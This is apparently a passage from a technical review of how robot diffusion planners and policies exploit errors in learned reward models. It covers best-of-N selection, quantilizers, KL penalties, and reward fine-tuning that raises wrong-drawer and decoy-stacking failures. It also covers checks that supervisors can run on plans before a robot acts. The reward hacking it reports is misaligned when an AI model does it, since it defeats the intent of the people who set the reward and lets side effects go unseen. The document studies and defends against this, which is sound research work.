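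When true returns ranked the pairs, this calibrated rule opened the drawer and moved the plate in every run. It never searched against the human-label reward model. Even so, it earned less on these tasks than the cloned policy did without planning, so it helped there by limiting the damage from a bad reward model. It was too cautious when opening the window, where harder search would have helped.

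True returns aren't available on a real robot, so a person has to rank the pairs. When the person who had labeled the training clips also ranked the pairs for calibration, the robot opened the drawer in only 5 of 10 runs. It succeeded in all 10 with the other person's rankings, and also with the first person's rankings after a correction for their many ties. Calibration can't reveal a mistake that the evaluator shares with the reward model.

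Comparing several reward models gives only partial protection, because models trained on the same labels make similar mistakes. Their disagreement understated the true error by a factor of up to 2.8. Collecting new labels on the planner's own behavior worked better. Bakshi and Bose used half of their 500 labels on clips of that behavior and penalized plans on which five reward models disagreed. Hard search then scored 975 on the drawer task, more than the cloned policy.

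These results all come from simulation, with small networks, two human judges and mostly ten runs per setting. The guarantee also covers only the choice among proposals at each moment, not consequences beyond the 20-step horizon.

### Selecting among diffusion plans

The bound applies to any set of proposals, so it also holds for a planner that draws $N$ plans from a diffusion model and executes the best-scoring one. The size of the errors may differ, because MPPI's proposals are noisy copies of one plan, whereas a diffusion model generates plans that each resemble a recording. A reward model could well be more accurate on the diffusion model's plans, but this would need to be tested with diffusion planners.

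Drawing unguided plans and selecting among them works well when measured by return alone. In *What Makes a Good Diffusion Planner for Decision Making?*, Lu, Han and colleagues (2025) trained and evaluated more than 6,000 diffusion models on simulated tasks. Selection beat both gradient guidance and return conditioning in mazes, but return conditioning did slightly better than selection in a kitchen where an arm does several chores. They suggest that selection wins when good plans are already common in the data, as they were in the mazes but not in the kitchen. If so, selection works best when little search is needed.

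In *Prior-Guided Diffusion Planning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Ki, Oh and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the planner that Lu, Han and colleagues recommended and varied the number of candidates from which a learned return predictor chose.

| Average score | 1 plan | 5 | 10 | 50 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen, two datasets | 52.9 | 71.4 | 75.5 | 74.8 | 67.2 |
| AntMaze, one medium-sized maze | 66.6 | 86.4 | 86.0 | 80.8 | 62.2 |
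| AntMaze, all four versions | 71.0 | 79.1 | 79.0 | 79.9 | 75.0 |
| Simple mazes, three sizes | 39.7 | 125.4 | 141.9 | 158.5 | 164.2 |
| Walking, nine datasets | 60.2 | 80.4 | 81.2 | 83.0 | 83.8 |

In the kitchen and in one AntMaze version, the score rose and then fell as the number of candidates grew, much as in the speed example. In the worst case, choosing among 500 plans did worse than taking the first one. In the simple mazes and in walking, more candidates kept helping on average. Ki and colleagues attribute the declines to the predictor overestimating the value of plans unlike the data, and their pictures show such plans in a large simple maze at 500 and 5,000 candidates. Even so, the score in that maze was highest at 500. The robot executes only the start of each plan before replanning, which may have kept these plans from doing much harm.

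These experiments are the closest parallel to Bakshi and Bose's, but they used a return predictor trained on correct rewards. They show a planner exploiting prediction errors, but don't test what a diffusion planner does with a reward model trained on human preferences.

Ki and colleagues' remedy, Prior Guidance, changes the noise that denoising starts from. A small network learns to produce starting noise that turns into high-scoring plans, and pays a penalty for departing from the usual bell curve. If denoising is deterministic and reversible, every plan corresponds to exactly one starting noise, so

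$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{new plans}\,\|\,\text{reference plans}) = \mathrm{KL}(\text{new noise}\,\|\,\text{usual noise}).$$

The distance between distributions of plans is normally intractable, but here it reduces to a simple formula for two bell curves. With one plan per decision, the method scored 81.3 in the kitchen and 83.4 in AntMaze, higher than the paper's rebuilt version of an existing planner with any number of candidate plans tested. The original version, choosing among 50 plans, scored slightly higher in the kitchen (83.8). Denoising in a few steps is only roughly reversible, so the penalty is approximate in practice.

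#### Selecting actions from a robot policy

Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, tested selection on π0.5, the flow-matching VLA. In 60 simulated household tasks, some near obstacles or a simulated human hand, the policy generated up to 75 action chunks at each decision. A physics simulator predicted what each chunk would do and scored it, giving safety and progress equal weight. Khattar and colleagues then introduced errors into the simulator, either misplacing objects by about 10 centimeters or making the arm respond too weakly or too strongly.

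With an accurate simulator, going from 1 candidate to 75 raised the share of runs that finished the task safely from 43.8% to 49.8%, and cut the share with a safety violation from 10.3% to 4.5%. With the faulty simulators, safe completion still rose to 47.0%, but violations fell only to 9.1%. On average, then, searching against a faulty score removed most of the safety benefit of search but did not make the robot more dangerous than no search.

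Some tasks got worse with more candidates. When a robot that misjudged where objects were had to hand over a soda can, safe completion fell from 50% with 5 candidates to 10% with 75. When it placed a banana and the simulator underestimated the arm's response, violations rose from 40% with 5 candidates to 80% with 50. Khattar and colleagues chose these cases after seeing the results, and each is based on ten runs, so they show that this can happen but not how often.

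A planner can discard every candidate that the simulator predicts to be unsafe and choose the best of the rest, but this rule can let through more unsafe actions as the number of candidates grows. When Khattar and colleagues applied it to saved decisions with misplaced objects, the number of unsafe actions it let through rose from 95 with 5 candidates to 161 with 75. With more candidates, the planner is more likely to find a high-scoring action that is dangerous but that the simulator predicts to be safe. No rule that uses only the simulator's predictions can remove such an action.

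Choosing among candidates at random, with better odds for higher scores, raised safe completion from 47.8% to 52.2% when the simulator overestimated the arm's response. Reweighting safety and progress to fit the accurate simulator gave mixed results. With misplaced objects, the fitted weight on safety was zero, apparently because the safety predictions had become too unreliable to help, and violations rose slightly.

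The number of candidates beyond which the choice gets worse depends on how they are scored. *RoboMonkey* (2025) compares two learned scores for actions from OpenVLA, a robot model that is not diffusion-based. With one score, the chosen action moved further from the demonstrator's once there were more than 8 candidates, while with the other it kept getting closer up to 64.

### Steering beyond the samples

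Selection can only pick a plan that the network has generated. In the speed example, the best of 100 draws has, on average, a speed of about 2.5 and a true return 1.14 above the reference average. The gain is still positive at 10,000 draws. By contrast, a tilt of strength 6 centers the plans at $x=6$, a value that only about one in a billion draws from the reference distribution exceeds.

A gradient guide can go that far without searching through samples, because it edits the plan directly. In this example, its gradient stays at 1 however extreme the plan becomes. The denoising network pulls the plan back toward familiar ones, but a high enough guidance scale outweighs that pull. Guidance in real planners is also inexact, which adds error even when the reward is right.

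No single guidance scale is safe for every task. Jeon and colleagues found that the best scale differed between tasks in the same maze, depending on how far an extra target lay from the usual route. An unusual task needs stronger guidance, and the plan then leaves the region where a learned score is reliable.

Return conditioning has a similar limit. *Diffusion Model for Data-Driven Black-Box Optimization* (2024) describes a test of the Decision Diffuser on the simulated hopping robot. The highest possible return was 400, but asking for more than 320 lowered the return the robot earned. So a high target return can still produce plans unlike the data, even though the model is trained only to fit the data.

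One response is to apply the learned score to unfamiliar behavior less often. In *Diffusion-DICE*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2024) argue that guidance and selection both exploit errors in the score because they apply it to generated actions that may not resemble any in the data. Their method, for diffusion policies, trains the guide only on recorded actions, then uses the score to choose among a few guided candidates. This leaves fewer chances to exploit an error, but the final choice still relies on the score.

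### Limiting how much more likely a plan can become

Rare events can become much more likely even when the KL divergence is small, so a small divergence does not guarantee safe behavior. Suppose one plan in a million under the reference distribution is disastrous, and the learned score mistakenly rates it 11.6 points above all the others, which have equal scores. Tilting at $\alpha=1$ raises the probability of choosing the disastrous plan to about 10%. The KL divergence is only about 1.04, less than the 2 at the best setting in the speed example.

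Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the quantilizer, a stricter way to stay close to a reference distribution. Instead of maximizing a score, it ranks the distribution's options by score and picks at random from the top fraction $f$. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that a system that maximizes a goal can do harm if the goal omits something its operators care about. For example, a stock-trading system might ignore whether it causes a crash.

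No plan can then become more than $1/f$ times as likely as before. If $H(\tau)$ is the harm a plan does, which is never negative, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantilizer}}[H] = \sum_\tau p_f(\tau)H(\tau) \;\le\; \sum_\tau \frac{p(\tau)}{f}H(\tau) = \frac{1}{f}\,\mathbb{E}_p[H],$$

where $p_f$ is the quantilizer's distribution. Nobody has to know what the harm is or which plans cause it. A quantilizer with the same KL divergence of 1.04 picks from the top 35% of plans, and chooses the disastrous one at most 2.8 times in a million. The exponential tilt has no such limit, because the factor $\exp(\alpha\mathcal{J}(\tau))$ grows without bound as the score rises.

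This caution need not reduce the true return much. In the speed example, picking at random from the top 10% raises the true return by 1.19, more than the best possible tilt does. A diffusion planner could approximate this by drawing 1,000 plans and executing a random one of the 100 with the highest scores. Best-of-$N$ selection has a similar limit, since it can make a plan at most $N$ times as likely.

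The limit helps only with harms that are rare to begin with. If one reference plan in ten misses a drawer handle, a limit that lets a plan's probability rise tenfold allows the robot to miss every time. Bakshi and Bose's best-of-16 selection multiplied no action's probability by more than 16 and still lost almost a third of its return on the drawer task. The limit also compares the robot with the trained network rather than with the demonstrators, and the network may generate plans that no demonstrator would have carried out.

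Replanning weakens the limit further. If each decision can make an action 10 times as likely, 150 decisions can in principle make a sequence of actions $10^{150}$ times as likely, which is effectively no limit. Executing more of each plan before replanning would mean fewer decisions and a tighter limit on the whole episode, but the robot would also respond more slowly to a person who steps in.

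## What reward fine-tuning does to a diffusion policy

In the cases described so far, the network's weights stayed fixed, so the exploitation came from planning. Engineers also train the weights of diffusion policies on reward, and the robot can then act on a mistaken score without searching for high-scoring plans as it runs. A diffusion policy trained this way is also an RL policy, so the contrast between diffusion policies and RL policies can hold only partly. How far it holds depends on what the training changes and how good the reward is.

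### Treating denoising as a series of decisions

Many RL algorithms make actions more likely if they led to good results, which requires computing how likely each action was. For a diffusion policy, that would mean adding up every denoising path that could have produced the action. Allen Ren and colleagues avoided this with DPPO (Diffusion Policy Policy Optimization), which treats each denoising step as a separate decision. A single step draws from a bell curve, so its probability has a simple formula. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CRITICHACK*, fine-tuned policies for a robot arm in this way:

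1. Run the policy in simulation. At each decision, save every partly denoised action chunk, from pure noise $x_K$ to the finished chunk $x_0$.
2. Execute the first four actions of the finished chunk and continue until the episode ends and the reward arrives.
3. Estimate the advantage $A$ of each decision, which is how much better things went afterward than a second network had predicted.
4. Assign that advantage to every denoising step of the decision.
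5. Adjust the weights to make steps with a positive advantage more likely and steps with a negative one less likely, then collect new runs.

Step 5 uses a standard RL algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimization). If $\rho$ is the new probability of a denoising step divided by its old probability, PPO maximizes the average of

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,0.8,\,1.2)\,A\big).$$

The random noise in each denoising step lets training try small variations. If the episode goes better than expected, training moves the step's mean toward the value drawn. Once this has made the step 20% more likely, making it even more likely doesn't improve the training objective until the next batch of runs.

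Planners can be trained on reward too. *DiPLO* (Omar, Sanokowski and colleagues, 2026) applies a method related to DPPO to a humanoid robot's diffusion planner, which generates the future motion of both the robot and the object it is handling. A separate controller with fixed weights follows the plan. The pretrained planner succeeded in 45% of pick-carry-place runs. It succeeded in about 99% after one stage that removed its need for a reference motion and another that trained it on reward. A system can therefore still output predicted states after training on reward has changed how it generates them.

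### Learning which noise to start from

In 2025 Andrew Wagenmaker and colleagues introduced a lighter method that leaves the diffusion policy unchanged. It trains a small second network to choose the starting noise, much as Ki and colleagues' Prior Guidance does for planners. Yin, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *PlayWorld*, describe the procedure:

1. Give the current observation $o$ to the small network, which outputs starting noise $w$ in place of the usual random draw.
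2. Let the frozen diffusion policy turn that noise into an action chunk, $a = g(o, w)$, and execute it.
3. Record the observation, the noise, the reward and the next observation.
4. Train the small network to choose noise that leads to higher returns.

The RL algorithm treats the noise as its action and the diffusion policy as part of the environment, so it doesn't need a gradient through the denoising steps. An engineer can undo the training by deleting the small network that chooses the noise and sampling the noise at random again, whereas undoing DPPO requires a saved copy of the old weights.

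### Conditioning on advantage

Flow-matching policies don't provide explicit action probabilities either. According to Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *VLAW*, Physical Intelligence's π*0.6 gets around this with a supervised loss that takes advantage as an input. In outline, advantage conditioning works like this:

1. Collect a batch of runs, including failures.
2. Estimate whether each action was better or worse than the policy's average from the same situation.
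3. Train the policy to reproduce all the actions, with that estimate as an extra input.
4. When the robot runs, set the input to "better than average".

This resembles return conditioning, but it compares actions taken in the same situation, so an action gets no credit for an easy starting position. If the estimate also averages over chance outcomes, it avoids the optimism of return-conditioned models.

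With a yes-or-no label, Bayes' rule also limits how far one round of training can move the policy:

$$p(a\mid o,\text{good}) = p(a\mid o)\,\frac{p(\text{good}\mid o,a)}{p(\text{good}\mid o)} \;\le\; \frac{p(a\mid o)}{p(\text{good}\mid o)}.$$

If 30% of actions from a situation count as good, a perfectly trained model makes any one of them at most 3.3 times as likely as before. A quantilizer has the same kind of limit, and repetition weakens both in the same way. After five rounds of training, an action could be about 410 times as likely as it was at the start.

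Guo and colleagues use a simpler relative of this method, in which the policy imitates only successful runs. They show that it approximates RL with a KL penalty. The ideal policy under such a penalty is the old one reweighted by $\exp(A/\beta)$, where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, and training can approach it by weighting each recorded action in the flow-matching loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\big[w(o,a)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{FM}}(o,a)\big], \qquad w(o,a) = \exp\!\big(A(o,a)/\beta\big).$$

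Keeping successes and discarding failures replaces these weights with ones and zeros, so the reward acts by selecting what the policy imitates.

Preference tuning needs no separate reward model because it directly makes the preferred run in each pair more likely relative to the other. TORA uses it for planners, and *Forward KL Regularized Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Policies* (Shan, Fan and colleagues) uses it for policies.

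All of these approaches appear in robotics research from 2026, but that doesn't show how many commercial robots use each. Luo and colleagues and Omar and colleagues train the denoising steps, while Yin and colleagues steer the starting noise. Guo and colleagues note that methods like PPO usually need so many runs that researchers have tested them mainly in simulation. Advantage conditioning and filtered imitation can learn from a saved batch of runs, which makes them better suited to large VLAs on real robots.

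### More successes and more wrong drawers

Luo and colleagues tested a reward that a learned model computes from camera images. A simulated arm had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. The reward model, Robometer, used eight frames from each run to estimate the probability that the robot had followed the instruction.

A run succeeded if the middle drawer ended at least 54 millimeters open. A failed run was a "wrong-object failure" if the upper drawer opened more than 20 millimeters further. The initial policy, trained only on demonstrations, succeeded in 17.2% of runs and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. Each round of fine-tuning used 5,040 episodes and could change every weight in the denoising network. As a control, Luo and colleagues trained the same policy on the simulator's own measurement of how far the middle drawer had opened.

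| Reward used in training | Change in success (points) | Change in wrong-object failures (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B, another vision-language reward model | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer's published training recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| True opening of the middle drawer | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Wrong-object failures rose in all five training runs with Robometer. With three more runs for each reward, the gap between Robometer and the true measurement was 8.3 points, which is very unlikely to be due to chance ($p = 0.0002$).

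Training made the robot better at opening drawers in general, including the wrong ones. A second experiment, which started from a policy with some earlier reward training, compared the same episodes before and after further training. Among the runs that had failed in other ways, 302 became successes and 189 became wrong-object failures. Only 45 runs changed from successes to wrong-object failures.

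The effect carried over when Luo and colleagues ran the policies on a real arm without further training, in 120 trials per condition. Wrong-object failures rose from 8.3% to 24.2% after Robometer training, but to 10.0% after training on the true measurement. Success rose from 10.8% to 17.5% with Robometer and to 20.0% with the true measurement. The size of the 14-point gap in wrong-object failures between the two trained policies is uncertain, with a 95% interval of roughly 4 to 25 points.

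### Which outcomes grow

The exponential tilt explains the pattern. Let $p(c)$ be the share of the initial policy's runs that end in outcome $c$, and let $r$ be the learned score. Under a tilt of strength $\alpha$, the new share is

$$p_\alpha(c) = p(c)\,\frac{\mathbb{E}[e^{\alpha r}\mid c]}{\mathbb{E}[e^{\alpha r}]} \;\approx\; p(c)\Big[1+\alpha\big(\mathbb{E}[r\mid c]-\mathbb{E}[r]\big)\Big].$$

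The approximation holds for small $\alpha$, where $e^{\alpha r}$ is close to $1+\alpha r$. Under weak optimization, an outcome therefore becomes more common if its average score is higher than the average of all the runs it is compared with, even if successful runs score higher.

Robometer gave the initial policy's successes an average score of 0.64 and its wrong-drawer failures 0.61. The average over all runs was 0.32, because most were other failures that scored about 0.18. Since successes and wrong-drawer failures both scored well above average, the approximation predicts that both will increase at $\alpha = 1$, successes by 5.5 points and wrong-drawer failures by 4.1.

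Luo and colleagues also reweighted the initial runs with the full formula, choosing $\alpha$ to match the rise in score during training. This predicted that success would rise by 9.7 points and wrong-object failures by 7.2 points. Over eight training runs, they rose by 10.0 and 10.2 points. An exact match would be surprising, because fine-tuning can create new behaviors, while reweighting can only change how often existing ones occur.

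Under strong optimization, the highest scores matter most. Luo and colleagues tested this with a form of noise steering, in which a small selector learned to choose among 24 fixed noise sequences for a frozen denoising network. In five training runs, the selector learned from Robometer's scores, and by the end the robot opened the wrong drawer 75% to 88% of the time and succeeded only 6% to 9% of the time. When the selector learned from the true measurement instead, the robot succeeded 56% to 91% of the time with the same frozen network. Freezing the network therefore offers little protection if some starting noise already produces the wrong behavior.

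### A prediction made before training

A stacking task was a harder test of the rule. The robot had to put a bright red cube on a wooden block while ignoring a decoy cube. The initial policy tended to choose a cube by its position, so when it stacked the decoy, it usually did so instead of stacking the target. The relevant comparison was therefore between the scores for these two outcomes.

Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made with the cube from the lower position, whichever cube it was. When the target was in the upper position and a similar red decoy was in the lower one, decoy stacks averaged 0.67 and target stacks 0.55. Luo and colleagues predicted that training on these scores would favor the decoy, and decoy stacks rose from 20% of runs to 69%. Training on true success instead eliminated decoy stacks.

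With the two cubes swapped, they predicted no increase in decoy stacks, and the rate fell from 18% to zero. They predicted the same for a third setup, in which the policy trained with both red and blue decoys, and the rate was again zero.

In the swapped setup, decoy stacks scored 0.52, well above the average of 0.34 for all runs, so comparing them with that average would have given the wrong prediction. The rule requires knowing which outcomes replace which, and that may be hard to work out for a long household task.

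### Why accuracy and rising success miss the problem

An engineer would probably test a reward model by checking whether it scores successes above failures. Robometer scored a randomly chosen success from the initial drawer policy above a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time. The rate was only 54%, close to guessing, when the comparison was with a wrong-object failure.

The overall figure is a weighted average:

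$$0.17 \times 0.54 + 0.83 \times 0.91 \approx 0.85,$$

where 0.17 is the share of failures that involved the wrong drawer and 0.91 is Robometer's accuracy on the rest. Even if every wrong drawer had outscored every success, the overall figure would still have been 0.76.

Watching the success rate during training doesn't help either, because the policy really does succeed more often. Robometer's scores depend on whether the robot opens a drawer, but mostly not on which drawer it opens. When Luo and colleagues changed the instruction to name the top drawer, Robometer and RoboReward-8B both still gave higher scores to runs that had opened the middle one.

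### Checking and repairing the reward

The rule leads to a check that engineers can make before any fine-tuning:

1. Run the initial policy a few hundred times.
2. Label each run as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score the runs with the proposed reward.
4. Reject the reward if wrong-object failures score higher, on average, than the runs they compete with.

The check used 120 to 512 runs in these studies, about a tenth or less of the number needed for fine-tuning. Its predictions were correct in all nine studies, including seven where Luo and colleagues made them before training. On a real robot, a person can label the runs by watching video. However, someone has to know which kind of failure to look for, and the check can't score a failure that the initial policy never produces.

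Luo and colleagues have a label-free repair for rewards that fail the check. After each simulated run, a program copies the saved scene and returns every object the instruction doesn't name to its starting position. It then renders the images again and gives them to Robometer. Opening the upper drawer now earns no reward, because that drawer looks untouched.

With this reward, success on the drawer task rose by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures rose by only 1.9 points, about the same as with the true measurement. In the stacking setup that had gone wrong, decoy stacks fell to zero and success rose from 19% to 82%. On the real arm, 10.8% of trials had wrong-object failures.

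A simpler rule, which gave no reward if any unnamed object moved more than a millimeter, failed on the drawer task. The initial policy had also nudged another drawer in 85 of its 88 successes, and training on the rule cut successes from 88 to 25 in 512 runs.

The repair also hides side effects, which is a safety problem. If the robot knocked over a glass while opening the correct drawer, the program would stand the glass up again before Robometer evaluated the scene. The repair removes the reward for moving the wrong object but adds no penalty for damaging it.

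### False positives and changes of wording

Other visual reward models make errors that training could exploit. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to assemble a nut, using only a general vision-language model's predictions of success as reward. The predicted reward rose during training, but the robot never completed the task. The model often labeled the task successful too early, for example as soon as the robot had picked up an object. The learners were not diffusion policies, but the errors came from the reward model, so the same problem could arise with a diffusion policy.

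Their remedy is to rewrite the instruction that the reward model receives before the robot starts learning. A second model proposes new wordings, and a program tests each one on a few labeled demonstrations. It keeps the wording that maximizes

$$\text{share of failures rejected} + 0.01 \times \text{share of successes accepted}.$$

Because the weight is small, false positives lower the score far more than missed successes do. A wording that rejects everything still scores 1.00 out of a possible 1.01, so the program restarts the search several times to avoid settling on such a wording. Gumbsch and colleagues report better learning with the revised instructions across several tasks.

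A model can judge the same robot run differently when the instruction is reworded, even if its meaning stays the same. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) scored 2,390 real robot runs under 21,673 paraphrases of their instructions. When the paraphrases switched between describing an action and describing its result, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite judged 61% of runs a success under one wording and a failure under another, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so for 16%. Larger models and explicit reasoning did not reliably reduce these contradictions.

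Two models trained specifically to score robot runs were steadier, at 9% and 11%. Across 11 models, the less stable ones also tended to choose worse runs when picking the best of 20. Because a fine-tuning run normally uses one fixed wording, an engineer's choice between two equivalent sentences could change what the policy learns, and the instability might never show up as noise.

Stability is not enough, though. RoboReward-8B, the model with the 11% rate, produced the largest rise in wrong-object failures on the drawer task.

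### Exploiting a learned world model

Some teams fine-tune policies inside a learned world model, which predicts what the cameras would show after each action. This saves robot time but adds another source of errors that training can exploit. Guo and colleagues explain that these models tend to predict success too often because their training data consist mostly of successful demonstrations. They retrained their world model on a VLA's real runs, including failures. Training the VLA to imitate successful runs, both real and simulated by the improved model, raised its real-world success rate by 39.2 percentage points over the original VLA.

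Yin and colleagues trained a world model on 30 hours of a robot playing with objects on its own, including many slips, collisions and missed grasps. They used noise steering inside this model to improve policies that had learned from ten or fewer demonstrations, and real-world success rose by up to 65%. A world model trained on human demonstrations more often predicted success when the robot would have failed. Policies fine-tuned in that second model improved less, and training became unstable as they exploited its mistakes. In some cases, their real-world success fell.

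Many policies that exploited a faulty world model still worked well on the real robot. Yin and colleagues suggest that these policies had also learned something useful, and that some of their bad behavior arose only in situations that occurred in the model but not in reality. But prolonged training could make a policy worse on the robot even as its results in the model improved. The researchers recommend testing on real runs to decide when to stop training, or keeping the policy close to its original version.

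### Whether a KL penalty prevents exploitation

The usual way to keep a policy close to its original version is to add a KL penalty. The tilt is the optimal result under that penalty, so Luo and colleagues' rule already covers this case. If wrong drawers score above average, a stronger penalty shrinks the increase in their probability but doesn't reverse it.

Their measurements fit this. The table shows how far policies had moved from their starting points, measured by KL divergence over the denoising steps of one decision.

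| Starting policy and reward | KL per decision | Change in success (points) | Change in wrong-object failures (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier reward training, Robometer, a quarter of the way through | 0.46 | +1.1 | +0.7 |
| Same, halfway | 1.01 | +3.1 | +2.0 |
| Same, at the end | 2.15 | +8.4 | +3.8 |
| Demonstrations only, Robometer | 2.46 | +10.0 | +10.2 |
| Demonstrations only, true measurement | 2.33 | +14.5 | +1.9 |

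Wrong-drawer openings increased along with successes from the first measurement, so stopping earlier would have reduced both. The last two policies moved almost equally far but had very different failure rates, so distance alone doesn't show whether a policy is exploiting its reward. Divergence also adds up across decisions, so 2.46 per decision allows up to about 185 over a 75-decision episode.

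These full fine-tuning runs limited the size of each update but did not penalize how far the policy moved in total. Two of the noise-selection runs had a weak explicit KL penalty but still ended with the wrong drawer open in more than 80% of episodes.

There is similar evidence from image models. Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, trained image generators on a score for whether the requested objects were present. The generators learned to leave out backgrounds. A KL penalty slowed the rise in reward, but runs with and without it showed similar faults once they reached the same reward. Adding a second reward based on human preferences delayed the problem but did not end it. These comparisons relied on looking at images, and a robot's mistakes may develop differently.

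The direction of the KL penalty can also matter. The tilt uses $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$, often called reverse KL, where $\pi$ is the new policy and $\pi_0$ the original. Shan and colleagues use forward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)$, in preference tuning. In a two-dimensional test with a reward that rose in one direction, the model tuned with reverse KL generated many high-reward points outside the training data, while the one tuned with forward KL stayed closer to the data.

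In theory, one would expect the opposite result. If a policy does something entirely new 10% of the time and otherwise behaves as before, its forward KL is only about 0.11, while its reverse KL is infinite. Shan and colleagues attribute their result to the loss that preference tuning uses in practice. In the usual version, the original model contributes only a fixed offset to each comparison, so every recorded behavior can become less likely as long as the preferred ones lose less probability. The forward version adds the ordinary denoising loss on the recordings, which keeps training the policy to reproduce them. The test is therefore stronger evidence for continuing to train on demonstrations than for forward KL in general.

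Fine-tuning from demonstrations still has one advantage over RL that starts from random actions, which is that people can find some failures before reward training begins and check how the reward scores them. The drawer policy, for example, opened the wrong drawer in 14% of its runs before it received any reward. This check becomes less useful as training introduces behavior that the original policy never showed.

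## What can be checked before the robot moves, compared with an RL policy

Checking a reward before training catches only the failures that someone thought to look for. A supervisor may be able to catch others just before the robot acts. Diffusion planners seem well suited to this because they output a planned path, while a typical RL policy outputs only its next action. However, checking the plan is useful only if the robot then follows it.

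### Four systems compared

The reactive RL policy in this table goes straight from observation to action.

| What a supervisor can inspect | Guided diffusion planner | Diffusion policy trained on demonstrations | Diffusion policy tuned on reward | Reactive RL policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted states | Yes, to the end of the plan | None | None | None |
| Spread of samples | Alternative plans | Alternative action chunks | Alternative action chunks | Usually small variations on one action |
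| Objective | A separate guide, plus habits in the weights | Imitation, with no reward | A reward used in training, which the weights may not match | A reward used in training, which the weights may not match |
| Training data | Recorded trajectories | Demonstrations | Demonstrations and the policy's own runs | Mostly the policy's own runs |
| Withdrawing the goal | Replace the guide or set its scale to zero | Change the instruction, if it has one, or retrain | Restore the old weights, or delete the network that chooses the noise | Retrain or load another policy |

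The planner's clearest advantage is its separate guide. Even if the guide is a neural network that nobody can interpret, a supervisor can give it pairs of plans and see which it scores higher. A company may have kept the reward function it used to train an RL policy, but testing that function shows what training rewarded, which can differ from what the policy learned.

A supervisor can use a policy's training demonstrations to predict what it will do. In a cup-grasping experiment by He and colleagues, the policy almost exactly reproduced one of its 30 recorded demonstrations each time, so a supervisor could find the one that best matches the current scene and watch it before the arm moves. This would work less well for a policy with varied training data, or after reward training has moved the policy away from its demonstrations.

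Sampled action chunks may all agree because of a bias in the model, so their agreement doesn't show that the other options are worse. When Pan and colleagues put a robot where left and right were equally good, every sampled chunk went to the same side.

RL systems can also produce plans. In model-based RL, a system learns to predict how the world responds to actions and can use those predictions to make a plan, which a supervisor could display. A planner trained on reward can still display its plan, as *DiPLO* shows. The important difference is whether a system shows a plan, regardless of whether it uses diffusion.

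A reactive RL policy makes no forecast of its own, but an engineer could add one by running the policy a few seconds ahead in a physics simulator like the one Khattar and colleagues used with π0.5. The forecast would be only as accurate as the simulator.

### What the supervisor approves

On the walking tasks, Diffuser replans after every action, so a supervisor who approved a 32-step plan would in effect have approved only its first step. Janner and colleagues started each new plan from the previous one, which probably keeps successive plans similar but doesn't guarantee it. Carrying out the whole approved plan would solve this, but the robot could not then react to surprises.

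Diffuser's planned actions may also not lead to its planned states, because nothing in its array forces the two to match. The Decision Diffuser may plan a next state on the far side of a wall. The network that works out the actions still outputs an action, and the robot may drive into the wall.

Choosing the plan with the best score can make this worse. Lu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Diffusion Planners by Self-Supervised Action Gating with Energies*, point out that a score for long-term return does not directly measure whether the robot can carry out the first few steps. The highest-scoring plan may therefore start with a movement the robot can't make.

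A diffusion policy does not output planned states. If its actions are position commands, a supervisor can work out the arm's path from them, but not what will happen to a cup in the gripper.

Many plans are too short for a person to review before the robot moves. The Go2 robot's plans, for example, last a fraction of a second, so any check on each plan has to be automatic.

### The restoration gap

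An early automatic check came from Lee, Kim and Choi (2023), in *Refining Diffusion Planner for Reliable Behavior Synthesis*. It uses the denoising network to test the network's own plans:

1. Take a finished plan $\tau$ and add a large amount of noise.
2. Run the denoising network to remove the noise.
3. Measure the distance between the restored plan and the original.
4. Repeat with fresh noise and average the distances.

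The result is the restoration gap,

$$\mathbb{E}_\epsilon\big[\lVert \tau - \mathrm{restore}(\tau + \sigma\epsilon)\rVert\big],$$

where $\sigma$ is the size of the noise. Because denoising pulls plans toward familiar ones, a sensible route tends to come back nearly unchanged, whereas a route through a wall tends to come back as something else.

Lee and colleagues prove that a threshold on this gap can separate sound plans from faulty ones. Let $s(\tau)$ be the network's estimate of the direction in which plans become more probable. The proof assumes that the length of $s(\tau)$ is at most $C$ for every sound plan and at least $C+\Delta$ for every faulty one. For a plan made of $d$ numbers, define

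$$A = \sqrt{d + 2\sqrt{d\log(1/\delta)} + 2\log(1/\delta)}.$$

If $\Delta \ge 2(\sqrt d + A)/\sigma$, then the threshold

$$b = \sigma\big(C\sigma + \sqrt d + A\big)$$

flags a sound plan with probability at most $2\delta$, and misses a faulty one with probability at most $2\delta$. The proposition as printed also allows any higher threshold, but that can't be right for missed plans, because a high enough threshold flags nothing.

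Suppose each moment of a plan has six numbers and both error rates must be at most 2%, so $\delta = 0.01$. A plan of 96 moments then needs $\Delta$ to be at least about $100/\sigma$, and a plan of 384 moments about $196/\sigma$, so longer plans need a clearer difference between sound and faulty ones. More importantly, the proof limits the errors that random noise adds to the test, but only assumes that the network responds differently to the two kinds of plan.

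To check this, Lee and colleagues used a large simulated maze and counted plans that crossed walls as faulty. Those plans had larger gaps than the others, and plans with larger gaps also scored lower when the robot carried them out. The researchers did not test whether the gap separates faulty plans from the rest in more complex tasks, where faulty plans are harder to define.

They also trained a second network to predict the gap and used its gradient to steer denoising. With this guidance, Diffuser's score on the tower-building task rose from 53.3 to 63.3. A map of the moments that raised the predicted gap highlighted wall crossings, abrupt turns and the step at which the arm knocked over its tower. Such a map would help a supervisor see what was wrong.

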